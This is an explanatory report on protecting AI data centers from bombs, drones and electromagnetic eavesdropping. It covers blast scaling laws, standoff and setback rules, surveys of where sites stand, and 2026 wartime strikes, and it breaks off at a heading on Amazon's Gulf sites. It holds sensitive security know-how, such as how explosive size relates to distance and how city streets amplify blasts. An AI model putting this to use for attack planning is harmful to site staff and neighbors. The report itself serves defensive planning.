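# Physical Security of AI Data Centers: Standoff Distance, Kinetic Attack and Electromagnetic Eavesdropping

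## AI data centers and the two physical threats to them

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts neighboring buildings as one data center when they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI, with a rule of thumb that they stand less than 10 kilometers apart. These sites face two main physical threats. The first is a kinetic attack, in which someone damages the buildings or machines with explosives, drones, missiles, gunfire or fire. The second is eavesdropping, in which someone picks up faint signals that the equipment gives off and works out what the computers are processing.

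Distance helps protect a data center against both kinetic attack and electromagnetic eavesdropping. For kinetic attack, the relevant measure is standoff distance, which is how far a building stands from the nearest point where an attacker could place a bomb or a vehicle. Zoning rules instead use the setback, the minimum distance they require between a building and its property line, a street or homes. A setback provides standoff only if a fence or a row of barriers keeps vehicles off the land it leaves open. City sites tend to have little setback or standoff.

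### Inside an AI data center

The computers stand in data halls, large rooms with long rows of racks. A rack is a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor. The racks used for AI hold accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, now in full production, contains 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors.

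Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working as one machine. Short, very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second network joins the racks. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the systems around this core into separate zones for computing, data storage, outside access, and management and monitoring by staff. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling plant to a separate effort, so it offers little on standoff.

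Electricity comes from the grid, on-site power plants, or both. The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was designed to start on its own natural gas generation and add a grid connection as it grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Diesel generators usually stand by for outages. Batteries have a growing role because the power draw of AI servers fluctuates sharply. It can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the GPUs themselves account for only about 40 percent of the power.

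Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and air cannot carry it away from tightly packed racks fast enough, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. According to NVIDIA, in its current racks this liquid passes its heat to a separate facility loop, which carries it to cooling equipment. That equipment is large and has to sit outdoors. As Epoch AI points out, it makes a big AI data center easy to recognize from a satellite, so an operator cannot rely on a secret location as a defense.

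### What sets it apart from an ordinary data center

The most obvious difference between AI data centers and ordinary ones is that AI data centers use far more power in the same space. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators for the power of their most typical rack. The average passed 11 kilowatts for the first time, but a few very dense sites raised the average, which was 7.8 kilowatts without them. The most common answer was still 4 to 5 kilowatts. NVIDIA's planning figure for a Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting is 227 kilowatts, about twenty times the survey average. That figure is a ceiling for sizing cables and cooling, and real workloads often draw less.

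Whole sites have grown in the same way. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the IEA. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch infers many of its figures from visible cooling equipment and expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

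An AI data center is an expensive target because it holds so much hardware in one place. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers accounting for 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. The estimate comes from a stylized model that assumes a US site with all its power from the grid and NVIDIA's previous generation of racks, but it does show that more of the money goes into the equipment in the data halls than into the buildings. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 of its newest GPUs. These fill some 560 racks, which would cover roughly one tennis court if they stood side by side with no aisles.

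Even an operator with enough money may not be able to replace them quickly. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading accelerator needs, to last until at least the end of 2027. An operator that loses a hall has to wait for supply along with everyone building a new one.

AI data centers also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training sets their values, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying a user's input by them, layer after layer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the work that produced it. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich put the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor. They also think the size of the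 weights helps the defender. The files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, as a person could with an algorithm, and it is hard to move them out unnoticed.

Model weights can be stored encrypted on a disk, but accelerators need them unencrypted to compute with them. NVIDIA's confidential computing protects data in use and now extends across a whole Vera Rubin rack. It defends against other software and against people with access to the machines, but the computation still runs on physical circuits that emit electromagnetic radiation.

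### Training and inference

Training, which sets a model's weights, can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, and they have to exchange results constantly. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of one machine can halt a run of several weeks, at sites where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Operators therefore save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume training. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, consists of many separate requests that an operator can spread over many buildings.

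Training can go almost anywhere with enough power, but sources disagree about whether inference has to be near its users. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls inference sensitive to delay and argues that sites close to users improve performance and lower bandwidth costs. Epoch AI thinks distance matters surprisingly little. A signal travels the 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model that writes 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a long answer. This argument is strong for chatbots, but Epoch makes an exception for uses such as self-driving cars and AI-driven games. Even so, the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* reports an IEA finding that data centers persistently cluster around population centers and fiber networks, so short delays are probably not the only reason to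 build there.

Training and inference sites offer attackers different targets. A training campus concentrates value in one place but often has room around it. Stargate Abilene occupies 875 acres; if the plot were square, its center would be more than 900 meters from the edge. An inference site may be one of many, so losing it does less damage, but it needs a complete copy of the model's weights. Each additional city site that serves a model is therefore another place from which someone could steal it. The IEA holds that AI's energy use has already shifted decisively toward inference. Brookings cites that finding alongside an earlier study, from August 2025, that found the trend unclear. Many sites do both training and inference.

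### Damage and interception

Damage stops the computers and cuts off service to the people who depend on them, while interception exposes secret information. IAPS, drawing on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, names the same two aims, sabotage and the theft of intellectual property, as the likely motives of states such as China and Russia.

The owner of a damaged data center knows about it at once. Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and Amazon soon confirmed the damage. Inference can move to other sites if they have room, and a training run can restart from its last checkpoint if a copy exists elsewhere and another cluster is free. In that case the owner mostly loses time and money, though possibly a lot of both. A victim of interception may never learn of it and cannot take back what was copied.

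A compromising emanation is an unintended signal from equipment that reveals the data it is processing. TEMPEST was originally a US government code name for the study and control of such signals, and now refers to the whole subject. Computer security researchers use the broader term side channel for any physical effect of computation, such as radio emission or power use, from which someone can infer secrets. A trace is one recording of such a signal during one run of a computation. IAPS lists side-channel attacks among the techniques that defenders neglect, and judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against them. It acknowledges that outsiders can hardly check this because the chip designs are proprietary.

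Leaking one terabyte (eight trillion bits) through electromagnetic emissions would take about three months if they carried a million bits a second without error. A thief who wants the whole file has better routes, including the data center's main and management networks, according to IAPS. But an encryption key may be only a few hundred bits long. The realistic worry is therefore that emissions could leak a small secret that gives access to a large one, or partial knowledge of how a model is built. The think tank RAND has proposed five levels of protection for model weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

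### Why distance helps, and when it fails

An explosion pushes a shell of compressed air outward. Overpressure, the rise in air pressure above normal as this blast wave passes, breaks windows and pushes in walls. As the wave travels, its energy spreads through more air, and a sphere twice as wide holds eight times the volume. Overpressure drops steeply near the charge and more gently farther out, so an extra ten meters of distance protects a building ten meters from the charge far more than one three hundred meters away. The drop is regular enough that engineers can describe it with a scaling law.

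A radio signal also weakens with distance, though more slowly. Beyond the immediate surroundings of its source, and with nothing in the way, it spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so its power falls to a quarter at twice the distance and a hundredth at ten times the distance. Engineers express this weakening, called attenuation, in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Moving a listener from 3 meters away to 300 weakens the signal by 40 dB, a factor of ten thousand, and walls usually weaken it further. The noise in the receiver does not fall with the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else the receiver picks up, drops until the signal is lost. Averaging many traces of the same computation can extend the distance at which this happens by recovering a signal too weak to see in one trace. Defenders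 therefore think in terms of inspectable space, the zone around equipment in which an eavesdropper could not work unnoticed or could be lawfully removed.

Drones can bypass standoff distance, which depends on stopping a bomb on the ground with a fence or barrier. A drone can fly over these and explode against the building itself, however wide the grounds. Small drones carry much less than a truck does, so the harm from any one of them is usually more local. Brookings notes that reinforced construction, jamming and air defenses are available but costly, and may not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

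The risk of radio eavesdropping comes from other tenants in the same building. Many data centers, especially in cities, rent space to several customers, whose equipment may stand a few meters apart with a wall or wire partition between them. The other tenant is entitled to be there and to run electronics all day. The inspectable space then ends at the partition, and shielding has to provide the 40 dB of attenuation that distance would provide on a wide site. Guo and Tomlinson raise a different problem about cloud customers who share the same hardware, where an intruder works through software and distance is irrelevant.

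### Kinds of evidence

Blast theory, backed by test explosions, can predict the pressure at a wall from a given charge at a given distance, but not whether anyone will set one off. Past attacks and foiled plots show what people have tried and how buildings and services held up, though there are few cases and the wartime ones may not apply to a city at peace. Site surveys measure how much standoff distance data centers have. Published guidance on protection records what engineers recommend, which does not prove that it works. Radio theory gives a rough limit on how far a signal can carry. Laboratory experiments can prove that a particular chip leaks, but usually with an antenna very close to one device and seldom among thousands running at once. Shielding standards and tests show how much signal a room blocks when it is new and its doors are shut. Expert assessments cover what nobody can measure,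 above all who would attack and how hard they would try, and are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Governments keep part of their TEMPEST work classified, so the open literature may understate what a well-equipped listener can do.

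## What distance does to a blast

Most official advice on standoff distance depends on a single scaling law, which engineers use to predict how hard an explosion in the open will push on a building. Under this law, a blast weakens sharply with distance, but the predictions are less accurate between tall buildings.

### Pressure and impulse

A detonation drives a shock front outward faster than sound, which travels through air at about 343 meters per second. As the front passes a point, the pressure there jumps almost instantly, then falls back within thousandths of a second. *A Review of Blast Loading in the Urban Environment* (Ratcliff, Rigby and colleagues, 2023) defines peak overpressure as the height of that jump above atmospheric pressure. A weaker phase of suction follows. It can make windows fall outward, according to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's manual *Site and Urban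 Design for Security* (2007).

When a shock front hits a surface such as a wall, it reflects, and the pressure on that surface can reach about 12 times the pressure in the incoming wave. The multiplier depends on how close the charge is and on the wave's angle, and is highest when the wave strikes head-on.

Damage also depends on how long the push lasts. Impulse is the overpressure summed over the time it stays above normal. A thin window pane responds so fast that whether it breaks depends mostly on the peak pressure. A heavy concrete wall takes longer to start moving, so it may withstand a very brief spike but collapse under a longer push at lower pressure. Engineers therefore use both peak pressure and impulse to judge damage. *A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction* (2026) uses a common method, which plots peak pressure against impulse and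 divides the chart with curves into minor damage, moderate damage, severe damage and total destruction.

### The cube-root law

Hopkinson and Cranz independently proposed the law that relates charge and distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the charge and W is the mass of explosive, usually converted to the mass of TNT that would have the same effect. Two explosions in similar surroundings produce the same peak overpressure at the same scaled distance, Z.

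The amount of explosive needed to produce a given peak pressure grows with the cube of the distance. Doubling every dimension of a charge gives it eight times the volume and mass. The blast wave keeps the same form but is twice as large, so the same peak pressure occurs twice as far away. Producing that pressure at three times the original distance takes 27 times as much explosive, and at ten times the distance it takes 1,000 times as much.

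By the same arithmetic, a large error in estimating the charge causes a much smaller error in the distance required. If a planner underestimates the charge by half, the building needs only 26 percent more distance to keep the peak pressure at the planned level. Estimates of the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut show how large the disagreement about a charge can be. Rigby's team calculated the size of the explosion from 38 data points, taken from social media videos, on when the blast reached known places. Estimates by other methods generally span a factor of seven. The cube root of seven is about 1.9, so even that much disagreement changes the distance for any given pressure by less than a factor of two.

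Damage also depends on impulse, which distance reduces less than it reduces peak pressure. Eight times the explosive at twice the distance produces the same peak pressure, but the push lasts twice as long because times in the scale model increase in proportion to lengths, so the impulse doubles. A heavy wall that survived the small, near charge might not survive the large, distant one. For that wall, doubling the distance makes up for less than an eightfold increase in explosive.

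FEMA calls standoff, the distance between a bomb and a building, the most important factor in how much damage a bomb of a given size does. It estimates that doubling the distance cuts the load on the building by a factor of three to eight, depending on the distance and the size of the charge. Studies of the 1996 bombing of Khobar Towers, a housing complex for US forces in Saudi Arabia, found that five times the distance would have significantly limited the damage and casualties.

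The scaling law has held up well in tests. Ratcliff and colleagues cite blast experiments in tunnels in which peak overpressures at full and small scale differed by 3 percent. Researchers can therefore study a city street with a model on a test range, as long as they shrink the street in the same proportion as the blast.

### Streets and neighboring walls

The standard formulas that convert Z into a pressure assume that nothing stands between the charge and the target, as Remennikov (2004) points out in *Evaluation Of Blast Loads On Buildings In Urban Environment*. They are less reliable in cities, where neighboring buildings can shield the target and reduce its load, or reflect the blast and increase it.

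A blast wave spreads in every direction over open ground, but in a street the buildings on both sides reflect part of it back. Close to the charge, these reflections trail behind the original wave, so a pressure sensor records two peaks. Neither is much higher than in the open, but the impulse is larger because both waves push on the walls. Farther along, the reflections catch up and merge with the front, raising the peak pressure above its open-ground value. This happens sooner in a narrow street, and tall buildings strengthen the effect because less energy escapes over the roofs. In spaces that resemble a tube or channel, the wave may keep a similar pressure over much greater distances, according to *Deep learning-based reduced-order methods for fast transient dynamics* (2022).

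Whether a street counts as narrow depends on the size of the charge. Ratcliff and colleagues report, from experiments and simulations, a scaled width beyond which reflections from one side of the street no longer affect the other. The actual width scales with the cube root of the charge's mass, so a street must be twice as wide to have the same effect on the blast from a charge eight times as large.

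In one set of simulations, a target wall stood behind model city blocks that covered the same share of the ground in each layout. When the wall was at the end of a street leading straight from the charge, the peak pressure at its center was 35.5 percent higher than with no buildings. When a block stood in the way, the pressure was 13.3 percent lower than with no buildings. By FEMA's rule that pressure falls by a factor of three to eight with each doubling of distance, the 35.5 percent increase is equivalent to moving the charge about 10 to 17 percent closer. The increase comes from only one street layout, and a longer or narrower street could raise the pressure more. Still, it suggests that the short distances in a city matter more than the extra reflections.

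A protective wall can reduce blast pressure close behind it but raise it farther away. In small-scale tests, a wall reduced peak pressure for a distance behind it about equal to its height, or up to twice its height in other studies. Beyond this zone, waves coming over the top of some medium-length walls combined with waves coming around the ends, and the pressure was up to 40 percent higher than with no wall. A wall that shelters one building could therefore increase the load on another.

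Researchers have not found a simple rule for how a whole district of buildings changes a blast. In simulations with buildings scattered at random, the average impulse on a target wall was 11 to 13 percent lower than in the open. But where the charge had a direct line to the wall, the densest layouts gave the least protection. Results from other experiments conflict on whether dense surroundings raise or lower the impulse, partly because the teams measured density and confinement in different ways. *Blast wave interaction with structures* (Isaac, Alshammari and Pickering, 2023) notes that quick engineering methods exist for simple settings, but that an obstacle fundamentally alters the wave. A data center on a city block therefore needs a specialist to run a computer simulation of its own surroundings.

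### Trading distance for hardening

An owner who cannot keep a bomb far away can harden the building instead, with more concrete and steel, thicker glass and stronger connections between the windows and the frame. Designers compare what distance and hardening each cost for a given level of protection.

According to FEMA, ordinary construction is enough at large standoff distances. Closer in, the walls and windows need strengthening, and the cost of hardening rises and then levels off. Within about 50 feet (15 meters), it climbs very rapidly because the blast threatens the columns and beams that hold the building up. The cost of strengthening the lobby, mailroom and loading dock hardly changes with distance and is usually small compared with that of the whole project. Designing the frame so that the loss of one column does not bring down the rest also costs about the same at any standoff,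 since designers normally do it without assuming a particular bomb.

The leveling-off is partly artificial, because most federal criteria cap the pressure and impulse that walls and windows have to withstand. Once a building is close enough to reach the cap, each further foot of lost standoff increases the risk but not what the owner pays for stronger walls.

More standoff requires more land and fencing. For a square building 100 meters on a side, in the middle of a square plot, increasing the standoff from 15 to 30 meters takes about 50 percent more land and 23 percent more fence. An attacker would then need eight times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure at the wall. This is good value on cheap rural land, and FEMA holds that good site design costs less than hardening. In a central business district, the extra land may cost more than the building or may not be for sale at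 all. For a building on a narrow alley, FEMA's remaining options are to accept the risk or close the street.

Many city buildings are already in the expensive range. FEMA notes that they may stand less than 10 feet from the curb. At 50 feet, five times that distance, it would take 125 times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure. FEMA also quotes the State Department's view that a building with only a curb in front of it has no setback, because a curb does not stop a vehicle.

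### Which US guidance is in force

No US code sets a standoff distance for private data centers in general. The guidance that comes closest was written for government buildings or is voluntary, and most of the public documents are old.

FEMA 430, a 2007 manual, is voluntary. It expands on a chapter of FEMA 426, the Department of Homeland Security's *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings*, whose second edition is dated 2011. The Whole Building Design Guide, a website that carries federal building criteria, still lists FEMA 430 as active.

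UFC 4-010-01, *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018), covers military buildings. The current version is Change 3, from May 2024, according to WBDG's *About the UFC Program*, which includes documents from 2026. The standard grew out of the inquiry into Khobar Towers, which found that the Department of Defense had no such rules for its permanent buildings. It requires at least 50 feet between a new building and the outer edge of the cleared ground around the base perimeter. If the base keeps 30 feet clear outside its fence, 20 feet inside is enough. Existing buildings inside the perimeter are exempt.

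This 50-foot minimum is meant to limit harm to a building when someone attacks a different one nearby. It does not promise protection from any particular bomb, and the Department of Defense removed measures tied to a specific explosive weight in the 2018 revision. If planners expect an attack on the building itself, they use a separate Department of Defense manual (2008) to define the threat and the protection they want. An appendix on best practice recommends keeping explosives as far away as possible and hardening the building where there is not enough land. It also sets an absolute minimum distance that applies however strong the walls are. That distance is based on a fixed value of Z, so it doubles when the assumed charge is eight times larger.

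The military standard would fit an AI data center badly even on a base. It is meant to prevent mass casualties, and it covers only buildings that routinely hold at least 11 people and more than one person for every 40 square meters. A data center with 40,000 square meters of floor would need more than a thousand people inside to qualify. The Department of Defense recommends following the standard in exempt buildings where possible, and says that buildings that have to keep operating may need more than the minimum protection. But protecting a hall full of accelerators would have to be justified by the value of the machines and their service, which are not factors in the minimum standard.

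The Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process*, last revised in July 2024, applies to civilian federal buildings. In 2007 FEMA reported that the committee recommended at least 50 feet of standoff. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it still does, because CISA's *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers* lists the appendices on threats and countermeasures as for official use only.

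Private owners have to decide for themselves how much distance is enough. FEMA suggests scoring the threat, the value of what is at risk and its vulnerability from 1 to 10, then multiplying the three scores. In its sample assessment for a vehicle bomb, a data center scores 3 for threat, 8 for value and 9 for vulnerability. The result is 216, and anything from 176 up counts as high risk. More standoff would reduce the vulnerability score, and lowering it from 9 to 7 would bring the result down to 168, or medium risk. The numbers are only an illustration, and FEMA warns against treating the results as absolute thresholds, but they show how an unlikely attack can still justify spending on distance.

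### When the charge reaches the building

All of this assumes the charge stays outside a perimeter. FEMA's manual concentrates on vehicle bombs, and the military's best-practice appendix covers parked vehicles and hand-placed devices. A drone or missile that flies over the perimeter reduces R to nearly zero. The explosive then directly damages the material it touches, and the formulas for a distant blast no longer describe the main effect. The damage depends on the size of the charge and the strength of the structure.

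Some distance inside the building may still help. The Department of Defense recommends keeping critical assets away from the exterior. If critical equipment is in an outer room, the department recommends placing it where it is least exposed to blast and debris. The Interagency Security Committee covers drones in a separate 2020 guide.

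## How much distance data center sites have

Published surveys record where data centers are and sometimes how far they are from homes, but not how close a vehicle can get to their walls. Estimates of this standoff distance, based on land areas and zoning rules, suggest that a typical suburban site has tens of meters, while the largest AI campuses have room for hundreds.

### Where the computing stands

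Most operating data centers in the United States are in cities and suburbs, but most of those in development are in rural areas. The Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) compared an industry database with the Census Bureau's map of urban and rural areas. Of more than 3,000 operating sites, 87 percent were urban. Of more than 1,500 sites in development in February 2026, 67 percent were rural, and 39 percent were in counties with no data center yet.

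A New York University team using the same database found an even higher urban share. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 data centers lie inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas. The government defines those areas by whole counties, so they include a good deal of farmland. Maurizio Porfiri, who led the study, writes in *The Data Center Treasure Hunt* that nearly three-quarters of the sites are in dense urban areas and the rest are on the outskirts. The dense urban share is a better guide to standoff, since a site at the edge of a metropolitan county may have plenty of land.

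Both surveys count a small downtown server building the same as a gigawatt campus. Epoch AI tracks only large AI sites and covers 99 of them. Of those, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

The sites with the least standoff are the city-center buildings where telecommunications and internet companies connect their cables to one another. A downtown building usually follows the street line, so its standoff may be no more than the width of a sidewalk. Many of these buildings are colocation data centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, reports that one building often has 20 or more tenants. EnergyCapital HTX, a Houston news site, describes research by Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein that found at least one colocation provider in every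 US metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people.

Northern Virginia, a suburban cluster, is the largest data center market in the world, with 13 percent of global capacity in 2024. Virginia as a whole had about 340 data center buildings on 7,200 acres. If each building had one story and stood in the middle of an equal-sized square plot, its walls would be about 80 meters from the property line. Real distances vary widely. Extra stories leave more land open, but generators and substations occupy some of it, and a few big campuses raise the average.

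Many of these sites also have close neighbors. Nearly a third of Virginia's data centers are within 200 feet (61 meters) of a residential area, according to JLARC figures in FFXnow's *Fairfax County leads state in data centers near residential neighborhoods*. The share is 55 percent in Fairfax County, next to Washington, and 24 percent in Loudoun County, which is farther out and has more than three times as many sites. Residential areas have public streets, so a vehicle can probably get about as close as the homes are. In Texas, many data centers cluster in suburbs or near urban industrial zones, and some in Houston are close to homes, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025).

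The newest large sites are much farther from cities. Marek's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* describes a Realtor.com study of data centers with at least 50 megawatts of power. Those due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city center, up from about 27 miles for those opening in 2026. The typical large site opening in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it. In 2017 the figure was 116, though only eight large sites opened that year.

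Campuses in such places can cover hundreds of acres, but the standoff that matters is the distance from the fence to the nearest important building. An operator that builds data halls up to the edge of the plot loses most of that distance.

### What draws data centers to cities

Electricity supply has the most influence on where data centers are built. The NYU team tested many factors and found that the generating capacity of local power plants best predicted data center locations. Retired coal plants also attract data centers because their heavy power lines remain. The number of IT workers and the quality of broadband also mattered, while local water shortages seemed to matter less. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews earlier work on site selection and also ranks power first, followed closely by fiber-optic cables and internet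 exchanges.

Hospitals and financial firms often need urban colocation centers for quick responses and to comply with regulations, according to InnovationMap's *Your data center is either closer than you think or much farther away*, which covers the same research by Fang and Greenstein. Cloud companies can serve their customers from a distance.

Data centers also tend to be built near existing ones. JLARC traces Northern Virginia's cluster to mid-twentieth-century data processing firms that wanted to be near the federal government. An internet exchange arrived in the 1990s and attracted telecommunications companies. As the internet grew, data centers that were close together could share information faster, and specialized builders and technicians settled in the area. Virginia has also exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2010, which saved the industry $928 million in fiscal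 year 2023.

How strongly cities attract AI computing depends on the workload. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* predicts that training will need large campuses and that inference will drive building in and near cities. TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, also expects inference that needs fast responses to stay close to users. If Epoch AI is right that network delay hardly matters for chatbots, much chatbot inference could still run at sites with more space.

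### What pushes them out

The need for power also pushes data centers away from cities. A city grid that can supply a 20-megawatt building may be unable to supply a campus that needs several hundred megawatts. Data Center Frontier's trade article *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* cites the real estate firm JLL's finding that 64 percent of the capacity under construction in North America at the end of 2025 was in what JLL calls frontier markets, including West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio.

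Scarce land and local politics are also pushing data centers into new areas. In Virginia, JLARC found that developers were moving to new parts of the state as land ran short and local rules tightened in the north. Seattle, Nashville and Cleveland have put moratoriums on new data centers, according to Marek, and Monterey Park in California has banned them.

Porfiri doubts that the industry will spread out in the long run. In his team's population-based projections to 2050, AI growth reinforces the cities that already lead. Pew's list of projects is better evidence for the next few years because it records what developers plan to build. But it includes land companies are only holding for later, and some of those rural projects may never go ahead.

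### Where very large sites can still go

In *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Janosov (2026) looked for places that could take more hyperscale data centers, the very large type that cloud and AI companies use. The study divides the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagons and records each one's distance to high-voltage lines, substations and large power plants, along with its summer heat, flood risk, slope, population and protected land. Forty hexagons already count as hyperscale, most of them because their data centers draw an estimated 20 megawatts or more.

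Janosov then searched for other hexagons that resemble those 40. Each hexagon gets one score for power and another for environment and land, and only the lower score counts, so a cool climate cannot make up for a weak grid. The resulting national ceiling is 24 to 78 gigawatts, which is the area of the suitable hexagons multiplied by the power density of existing hyperscale areas, plus the current load. A second statistical method gives 26 to 106 gigawatts. The agreement between the two ranges is weak evidence for either, because both methods use the same data and the same 40 examples.

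The ceiling is probably too low, because it starts from a current hyperscale load of 4.5 to 5 gigawatts, which Janosov describes as a conservative lower bound. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) checked 403 sites against satellite images and estimated that they used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 8 to 11 gigawatts. If Janosov's data miss half the load everywhere, the ceiling should roughly double. The method also treats past choices as limits, so it leaves out campuses that generate their own power where the grid is weak.

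The study's hexagons are too large to show how much room a new site would have. Janosov gives the area of each as about 25 square kilometers, but 4,348 hexagons of that size would cover little more than 1 percent of the country. Each must actually cover about 1,800 square kilometers, which is larger than Greater London and can include both a downtown and open farmland. Suitable regions may be scarce, but a developer can often still choose between a cramped plot and a spacious one within the same region.

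### What setback rules require

Local zoning codes may require a setback for data centers. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, a guide for communities that want to restrict data centers, collects several of these rules and proposes a stricter one.

| Rule | Distance | Measured from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, landscape setback | 30 feet (9 meters) | Edge of the site | Appearance |
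| Tempe, Arizona | 500 feet (152 meters) | Property line of homes | Protecting residents |
| AI Now Institute proposal | Half a mile (805 meters) | Property line of homes | Less noise and air pollution |
| Atlanta and Phoenix, transit rule | Half a mile (805 meters) | Major transit stops | Saving land near stations for other uses |

None of these rules is meant to stop an attack, so any standoff they provide is accidental. Tempe's 500 feet applies only where a data center faces homes. On the other sides, a public road or a neighbor's parking lot can be much closer. Developers can also ask a zoning board to allow a smaller setback.

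Planning goals can conflict with security. In a University of Michigan guide for urban planners, Liang, Wizinsky and Dai (2026) list all-night security lighting and the look of fortified perimeters among the nuisances that data centers cause for their neighbors, along with noise from fans and diesel generators.

Industry standards come closer to dealing with attack. To earn the highest rating in the 2005 edition of TIA-942, a standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, a site had to be at least half a mile from major roads but within 10 miles of a major city. Visitor parking had to be at least 60 feet from the building, with barriers to keep vehicles from getting closer. The parking rule sets a real standoff distance, twice Phoenix's setback, but only for visitors' cars. The European standard EN 50600 relies more on risk assessment, in which the owner weighs natural hazards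 and dangers from neighboring sites. Both standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law requires them.

### From 30 feet to 300 meters

Phoenix's 30 feet is well inside the 50 feet where FEMA says the cost of strengthening a building climbs very rapidly. A large campus may be able to provide 300 meters, about 33 times as far. By the cube-root law, producing the same peak pressure at 300 meters would take roughly 35,000 times as much explosive as at 30 feet. If one person could carry the smaller charge, the larger one would be far too heavy for any truck.

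This comparison assumes open ground and leaves out impulse, so the advantage is smaller for a heavy wall, though still very large.

Distance on that scale takes a lot of land. A square building 100 meters on a side needs about 3.5 acres with 30 feet of open ground all around, and about 121 acres with 300 meters. The average Virginia site has 48 acres and more than two buildings, so few owners there could provide 300 meters. The first few meters add the most protection for the land they use. Increasing the distance from 30 feet to 30 meters takes less than twice the land, and an attacker would need about 35 times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure.

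### What a remote site costs to protect

A bigger site has a longer fence to watch. In the same example, the fence grows from less than 500 meters to 2.8 kilometers. A square campus of 875 acres, the size of Stargate Abilene, would need about 7.5 kilometers. Security Today's *Modern AI Campuses Need Layered Perimeter Security Systems*, a trade article, reports that sites of more than 50 acres often border poorly lit service roads and utility yards. Adding ordinary cameras does not solve the problem, because wildlife, blowing debris and passing traffic set off so many alarms that guards struggle to spot a real threat.

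Help may also take longer to reach a remote site. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises owners to counter forcible attack by deterring attackers, detecting them early and delaying them until someone can respond. The delay helps only if responders arrive before the barriers give way. A rural police force may have few officers on duty and a long way to drive, so the operator of a remote site may need stronger barriers or its own armed guards.

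Wide grounds make up for some of this by giving guards more warning. If someone notices an intruder at the fence, guards have several minutes to respond while the intruder walks 300 meters. A drone can cover the same distance in well under a minute.

To protect against espionage, NPSA recommends starting at the asset and building the layers of protection as close to it as possible. Spies succeed by going unnoticed, so detecting them matters more than delaying them. Controlling who enters the data hall and the rooms around it is more useful than having wide grounds. Still, a quiet location may help expose spies and attackers while they prepare. NPSA expects hostile groups to study a site before they act, and a stranger who lingers by a rural fence is easier to notice than one on a busy city street.

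## Data centers struck in war

In 2026, large commercial data centers became targets in two wars. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones struck three that belong to the Russian internet company Yandex. A fence and the open ground behind it cannot stop drones. These defenses mattered less than how many sites went down together and whether customers had copies of their data elsewhere.

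Operators' statements are the best evidence of damage, since few other people can get inside the buildings, but operators may understate the damage to reassure customers and investors. Governments that attack data centers are a better source on their reasons for attacking than on the results.

### Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain

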